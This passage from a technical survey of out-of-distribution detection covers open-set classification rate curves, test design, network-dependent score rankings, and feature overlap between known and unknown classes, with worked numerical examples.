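FPR95 also doesn't measure whether an accepted input gets the right label. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate curve to measure rejection and classification together. For every threshold, the curve plots the correct classification rate (the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly) against the false positive rate (here, the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts).

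In the earlier list of ten test inputs, the known ones had outlier scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and the unfamiliar ones 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Suppose the network gives the wrong label to the known input with a score of 2. These are four points on or along the curve:

| Highest score accepted | Correct classification rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 80% | 40% |
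| 10 | 80% | 100% |

When the threshold is loose enough to accept every input, the correct classification rate equals the network's ordinary accuracy, here 80%. The area under the curve is 0.72, lower than the AUROC of 0.92 for the same scores, because the misclassified input never counts as a success.

Dhamija and colleagues designed the open-set classification rate curve partly in response to plots of accuracy against confidence. Those plots change with the number of unknown inputs in the test, and also when the scores are rescaled. In one example, squaring the confidences of a group of networks made the group look better, although the inputs stayed in the same order. Neither the number of unknown inputs nor such rescaling affects the curve.

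The whole curve is more informative than its area, because two curves can cross. With SVHN house numbers as the unknown inputs, Dhamija and colleagues report these correct classification rates in per cent:

| False positive rate | "Other" class | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.1% | 30.2 | 33.9 |
| 1% | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| 10% | 69.8 | 68.9 |

Which method is better changes twice. The share of inputs classified correctly can also fall sharply at strict thresholds. A digit network trained with plain cross-entropy classified 90% of the digits correctly when it accepted 10% of Devanagari characters, but only 8% when it accepted 1% of them.

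When a single number is necessary, Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest the false positive rate at the threshold that keeps 95% of the network's ordinary accuracy. With MAE-H and the NINCO photographs, this rate was 35% for GHOST and 51% for the top softmax probability. Each is lower than the corresponding FPR95 because the threshold does not have to accept known inputs that the network mislabels.

### A test plan

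Reporting results separately for near inputs, far inputs and noise shows differences that an average would hide. If a system accepts 60% of near inputs, 10% of far inputs and 5% of noise, its average of 25% is well below the first rate and well above the other two. Noise tests are easy to run and can reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in tests on photographs, as happened with the original Mahalanobis score.

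The unfamiliar test images should contain none of the known classes. If 10% of them do show a known class, a perfect detector will still accept about 95% of that 10%, so its FPR95 can't fall below about 9.5%. A detector that wrongly rejects those images will look better than it is. NINCO excludes known classes for this reason, even from the background of its images.

The test should use several random splits into known and unknown classes, since some classes are much easier to reject than others. Jia and Chan's malware study treated six of nine families as known and used three splits, with ten training runs for each. On the Android samples, OpenMax had an average AUROC of 0.457 with a standard deviation of 0.200, so a single run could have made it look much better or worse than its average. More splits would be better than more runs per split, because the thirty runs covered only three of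 the 84 ways to choose six families out of nine.

The unknown classes used to test the method should not also be used to tune it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose every setting in their comparison using known inputs only. If a setting requires unfamiliar inputs, some unknown classes should be used for tuning and different ones for testing. Splitting images of the same classes between tuning and testing isn't enough, because the method would then have adapted to the kind of input it has to reject in the test.

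The known inputs similarly need to be split into three groups, one for training the network, one for setting the threshold and one for the final test.

### Rankings that depend on the network

A good result on one network may not carry over to another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on a convolutional network, VGG-13, and on a vision transformer. They used four sets of known images, three ways of training VGG-13 and five runs of each combination. For each case they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. These scores were in that group most often:

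| Network | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit | CTM, fDBD, energy | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Vision transformer | No consistent winner | Reconstruction error | pNML, residual, ViM |

Energy is a smoothed version of the maximum logit, and fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes. Reconstruction error and the residual both measure the part of an activation vector that the main directions of the training data don't capture. The pNML score is computed from the network's output.

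CTM, which compares an input's direction with the class means, was among the best scores on VGG-13 for middle and far images but not on the transformer. One explanation is that VGG-13's class means line up more closely with its output weights. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement, the values were 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformer. But VGG-13 started from random weights and the transformer from pretrained ones, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

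Changing only how a network is trained can change which scores work best. When VGG-13 was trained with a loss that lets it abstain, the Mahalanobis distance became one of the best scores for far images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, in which none of 21 scores was best for every training method.

The benefit of normalising the Mahalanobis distance varied too. Mahalanobis++ did better than the original in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it was rarely among the best scores on either. On 47 ImageNet networks, Mahalanobis++ was the best of 21 scores in 34% of the combinations of network and unfamiliar dataset, more often than any other score, while the original distance was best in 6%.

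NNGuide shows how far a ranking can shift. It was the best single choice on average over those 47 networks, and Rabinowitz and colleagues included it because it led a public ranking for ImageNet. But on MAE-H, its AUROC on NINCO was 0.55, close to guessing, compared with 0.83 for the top softmax probability.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores would work well for a new network from eight measurements of its class means and output weights. Their predictor, trained on VGG-13, recommended about eight of the 22 scores for ResNet-18. The best of these was 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the best single score they could have fixed in advance.

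This comparison favours any list over a single score, because it counts only the best score on the list. On the ImageNet networks, a random list of the same length did almost as well, with an average shortfall of 1.25 compared with 1.05. Someone using such a list still has to test its scores on the network in question to find the best one.

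## Unfamiliar inputs that both signals miss

An unfamiliar input can produce an ordinary activation vector, so no choice of score, layer and threshold catches every unfamiliar input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem follows from how classifiers learn, and that adjusting the score cannot fix it.

### Why a new class can resemble a known one

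Their argument about hidden-layer scores has four steps:

1. Training only requires a classifier to separate its known classes, so it has no reason to learn a difference that doesn't help with that.
2. A new class may therefore produce the same features as a known one, even if people can easily tell the two apart.
3. Where the features do differ, the difference may lie in only a few directions. Which directions matter depends on the new class, and the training data contain no examples of it.
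4. A distance score has to combine all the directions by some general rule, so variation in the irrelevant ones can hide the difference.

On this view, a distance score measures how unusual an input's features are, not whether the input comes from a new source or class.

To show the overlap in step 2, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of the test images correctly. When they used the Mahalanobis score to reject dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network that only has to tell cats from two kinds of vehicle can rely on fur and ears, which dogs have too. In a smaller network trained on automobiles and trucks, the top softmax probabilities for dogs overlapped entirely with those for trucks.

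These networks are extreme cases, since most classifiers have more than two or three classes and so have to learn more distinctions. They show that complete overlap is possible, but not how common it is.

### An input with a normal norm and distance

Suppose a network with three features has the class mean (6, 3, 2) for cats, and its other class means are far away. The features vary equally and independently within classes, so the Mahalanobis distance puts inputs in the same order as the Euclidean distance. These are four cats and a dog, which is an unknown class:

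| Input | Activation vector | Norm | Distance to the cat mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (7, 3, 2) | 7.9 | 1.0 |
| Cat 2 | (6, 3, 1) | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Cat 3 | (4, 3, 2) | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Cat 4 | (6, 5, 2) | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| Dog | (6, 2, 3) | 7.0 | 1.4 |

Rejecting the dog because its feature vector is too short requires a norm threshold above 7.0, which also rejects cats 2 and 3. Rejecting long vectors instead also rejects cats 1 and 4. A distance threshold below 1.4 rejects the dog along with cats 3 and 4. Even a rule that rejects only inputs failing both the norm test and the distance test rejects cat 3 if it rejects the dog. Comparing directions doesn't help either, because cat 4 makes a larger angle with the class mean than the dog does.

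In this layer, the dog's third feature is larger than its second, while for all four cats it is smaller. A rule based on this comparison would reject the dog and keep the cats, but nobody could know from the cats alone to use it. The rule also wouldn't work for every unknown class. For example, a fox at (6, 4, 1) has a norm of 7.3 and is 1.4 from the cat mean, and the rule would accept it because its third feature is smaller than its second.

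If a fox instead had the vector (6, 3, 1), the same as cat 2, no score computed from this layer could separate them. That includes scores based on the logits, because the network computes the logits from this vector.

### Telling overlap from irrelevant features

To measure the two causes separately, Li and colleagues used information that a detector in use wouldn't have. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. The unfamiliar images were textures, plants and animals from a collection called iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the thousand known ones. They then compared three AUROCs:

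- **Ordinary score:** the Mahalanobis score with all the features.
- **Selected directions:** the Mahalanobis score with only the main directions of variation in the known and unfamiliar images taken together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC.
- **Linear classifier:** a classifier trained to separate the activation vectors of known and unfamiliar images, then tested on other images from the same datasets.

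Suppose the AUROC is 0.78 before selecting directions, 0.90 after, and 0.95 for a linear classifier trained on labelled examples. Li and colleagues attribute the 0.12 gain from selecting directions to irrelevant features, and the classifier's 0.05 shortfall from a perfect score to overlap. The 0.05 difference between selecting directions and using the classifier has other causes.

In the real networks, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the linear classifier. But the selection didn't carry over from one kind of unfamiliar image to another. In the smaller transformer, the 32 directions selected for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images.

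Li and colleagues go too far in calling the linear classifier's remaining error irreducible. A nonlinear classifier might separate some of the vectors that the linear one does not, and the inputs might still differ at an earlier layer.

Some of the error they attribute to irrelevant features also seems fixable using known inputs alone. When they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in a ResNet-50 with one that weights every direction equally, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. Mahalanobis++, which their comparison leaves out, is another correction that needs no unfamiliar images. But no single correction suits every network. In the transformer that Janiak and colleagues examined, most of the separation came from low-variance directions, whose influence equal weights would reduce.

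### Replies and counter-evidence

No preprint posted by October 2026 seems to rebut the argument directly. The closest to a reply is *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), which describes the two sets of findings as complementary.

Balachandran shows that if the known and unfamiliar inputs have the same covariance, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score fitted to a single Gaussian depends on the distance between their means but not on the direction. For example, the dog at (6, 2, 3) and the fox at (6, 4, 1) lie on opposite sides of the cat mean and get the same score.

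Balachandran also measured how much this worsens detection in 19 test settings with images, text and documents. The paper compared the AUROC of a linear classifier trained on labelled unfamiliar inputs with that of the best score fitted only to known ones. The gap was 0.001 for a CIFAR-10 network given SVHN house numbers, and between 0.02 and 0.10 in most of the near settings. In the hardest setting, newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, it was 0.29. These results suggest that the problem is real but usually modest, though the gaps are only approximate because the linear classifier used the network's responses to having some of its parts switched off, while most of the scores used ordinary activation vectors.

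Stronger counter-evidence comes from Lee and Kang's *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), which doesn't address Li and colleagues' paper. Lee and Kang point out that a classifier trained and tested on images from the same unfamiliar dataset may learn to recognise the dataset instead of novelty. They therefore trained some linear classifiers on half of the unfamiliar dataset and tested them on the other half, and trained others only on different unfamiliar datasets. They compared both kinds with a score that needs no unfamiliar images and no tuning. The score is the logarithm of the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance minus the logarithm of the variance of the squared distances across classes. The table shows AUROCs in per cent, averaged over 11 ImageNet networks and 6 CIFAR-100 networks.

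| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, same unfamiliar dataset | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Linear classifier, other unfamiliar datasets | 91.7 | 74.7 |
| Score without unfamiliar images | 89.1 | 80.8 |

Li and colleagues' linear classifier corresponds to the first row, so it probably overstates what any detector of new classes could achieve. The drop to the second row supports their claim that the useful directions differ between unfamiliar datasets. On CIFAR-100, using examples of the wrong kind gave worse results than using none.

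But the third row shows that a score based on known inputs alone can still do well on average. For each ImageNet network, Lee and Kang also measured the direction in which each unfamiliar dataset's average differed from that of the known images. These directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.42 in measurements that reveal which class an input is near, but 0.91 in measurements that ignore class identity, such as the sorted list of distances to all the class means. The pattern of distances therefore carries a general sign of unfamiliarity that the raw features may lack.

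This weakens the conclusion that such scores are unsuited to the task, but it does not address complete overlap. If an image of a dog produces the same activation vector as an image of a cat, their sorted distances are also the same.

### Finding overlap in a test

An average AUROC over many unknown classes can hide a few whose scores overlap with those of the known classes, so each unknown class needs its own AUROC. For example, Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores performed close to chance on the "striped" class of texture images.

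When the AUROC for a class is near 0.5, training a linear classifier on some of its activation vectors and testing it on others helps find the cause. If the classifier also fails, the layer probably doesn't contain the difference, and a different distance won't help much. If it succeeds, the difference is there but the score gives it too little weight.

A third possibility is a mistake in the test. Balachandran got an AUROC of 0.326 for a class of office memos, far worse than guessing, although a linear classifier separated the memos perfectly. The memos were in the training data, so the network had learned them as a known class, and the score had been fitted to them as well. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. An AUROC below 0.65 for every score, despite a near-perfect linear classifier, is therefore a reason to check the training data. In a trial,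 this rule flagged 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and 1 of 32 correct tests.

### Unknown classes that people also confuse

The hardest known test for ImageNet networks is built from mislabeled images in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,597 validation images that an earlier review could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators examined each image, and a third joined when they disagreed. The final set contains 655 images that clearly show something outside the known classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

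These images come from the same source as the known ones, so a score can't separate them by differences in style or resolution. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on eight networks. EVA02-L, a large network, had an FPR95 of 65.0% with its best score, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were best on six of the eight networks, but even the best combination of network and score accepted 64.4% of the images.

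The set is deliberately extreme, because it contains only images that misled the people who first labelled them. The ImageNet training labels probably contain similar mistakes. If so, the networks learned to treat some of these objects as members of known classes, and the labelling mistakes partly explain why the networks accept them.

### Remedies for overlap

Broader pretraining gives a network more features, so fewer new classes should overlap completely with known ones. On the 655 images, the lowest FPR95 fell from 80.2% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet to 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was pretrained on a much larger collection. The gain is modest for such a large increase in scale. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks on ImageNet-OOD and found that even the largest had more than 5 percentage points of error from overlap.

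Some of the gain in other tests comes from pretraining on classes that are later treated as unknown. ImageNet-OOD comes from a larger version of ImageNet that is also often used for pretraining, and Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply in networks pretrained on that larger version.

Better features also don't help every score equally. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiments, the 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes greatly improved the maximum logit but raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance only from 0.540 to 0.588, perhaps because many of the extra features were irrelevant to the unknown classes.

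Training with sample unknowns, as Objectosphere does, can teach a network differences that it doesn't need for telling its known classes apart, but this helps mainly with inputs that resemble the samples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an added "unknown" class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

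They also tested outlier exposure, which trains the network to give every class the same probability on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Using photographs as the examples improved detection of most unfamiliar datasets, but not of MNIST digits. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered or differently sourced images of the known classes.

When no samples of unfamiliar inputs are available, *BootOOD* (2025) creates artificial ones by transforming the features of known inputs, and trains a small additional part of the network to give them smaller norms. It reports better results than other methods that use no real unfamiliar inputs, on two CIFAR datasets and a 200-class version of ImageNet. Artificial samples can sharpen the boundary around the known classes, but there is less reason to expect them to add a distinction that the features lack.

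A second signal helps only if it contains different information. Li and colleagues added the top softmax probability to the Mahalanobis score, which improved texture detection in some networks but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. Both signals come from the same layer, so they often fail together.

Names of possible unknown classes are a more promising second signal. Some networks learn from images with captions and can measure how well a picture matches a name. The score is then the known names' share of the total match:

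score = K / (K + U)

The score is K/(K + U), where K is the sum of the match values for the known names and U is the sum for a list of other names. If a picture of a Denison barb has K = 4 and U = 1, the score is 80%, and the picture passes as known. If the list also includes "Denison barb", with a match value of 16, U rises to 17 and the score falls to 19%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model list 20 close relatives of every ImageNet class, which gave about 19,600 other names. These are the results for the 655 images:

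| Method | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B, best score | 64.4 |
| SigLIP2-g, known names only, best score | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2-g with generated names | 51.3 |
| SigLIP2-g with the true names of the unknown classes | 6.0 |

SigLIP2-g, a network trained on images and text, did worse than DINOv3-7B until it was given the additional names. The method in the last row isn't a usable detector, because it requires knowing the unknown classes in advance. But its result shows that the network can distinguish most of these objects when it has the right names to compare.

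### A known object that is partly hidden

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that a network will reject a known object if too many of its usual features are hidden. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred photographs from their PASCAL VOC experiment. With sharp images, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the known objects and left the unknown ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 0.540.

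The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test only approximates real obstruction. Blurring affected the whole object while keeping its outline, whereas a tree in front of a bus hides one part completely and adds features of its own. The test also used the maximum logit as its score, so the result doesn't show how much worse a class-mean distance would perform.

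A more direct test would cover progressively more of each known object and record, at each step, the share of images that the system rejects and whether the network's label is still correct. The label matters because rejecting a bus is often better than calling it a train, but rejecting a bus that the network would still label correctly is clearly worse than accepting it.

Training on more classes might help by giving the network more ways to recognise each object, but Dietterich and Guyer didn't test this on partly hidden objects. A threshold set on held-out images that include such objects would reject fewer of them but accept more unknown inputs.

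People can also deliberately alter inputs to defeat scores of this kind.

### A new object beside a familiar one

A picture may show a known object and an unknown one together. Dietterich and Guyer predict, but did not test, that the known object will activate all its usual features, so the maximum logit will be high and the unknown object will go unnoticed. The prediction is less certain for a class-mean distance, because the second object can add features that move the vector away from the mean. For instance, OpenMax rejected a picture of an agama with a jeep, although it accepted each alone.

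*Building One-class Detector for Anything* (2023) tested such mixed pictures with networks trained on images and text. Scores for whole images did not separate mixed pictures from those without an unknown object, with AUROCs of around 0.5. This agrees with the prediction, although the scores came from comparisons with text, not from feature norms or class means.

In the paper, scoring each object in the picture separately and taking the largest difference between any two scores gave better results. If a known dog has an outlier score of 2 and an unknown object beside it has 9, the difference is 7. Two known dogs with scores of 2 and 3 differ by only 1. Two unknown objects with scores of 8 and 9 also differ by only 1, so the ordinary score is still needed for pictures that contain nothing familiar.

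Dietterich and Guyer likewise suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one. *Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (2022) argues that this suits real systems better than a single score per image, for example when a deer appears in a street full of cars. But *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes that object detectors learn to locate the known classes and ignore everything else. A detector may therefore treat the deer as background, in which case the deer is never scored.

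Standard tests can't reveal this failure. NINCO and the 655 images of Rozumnyi and colleagues both exclude any picture in which a known class is visible, so they contain no pictures with both known and unknown objects. A system that will process crowded scenes needs a separate test set of such pictures. The test should count the unknown objects that the detector never located separately from those it located but accepted as known.
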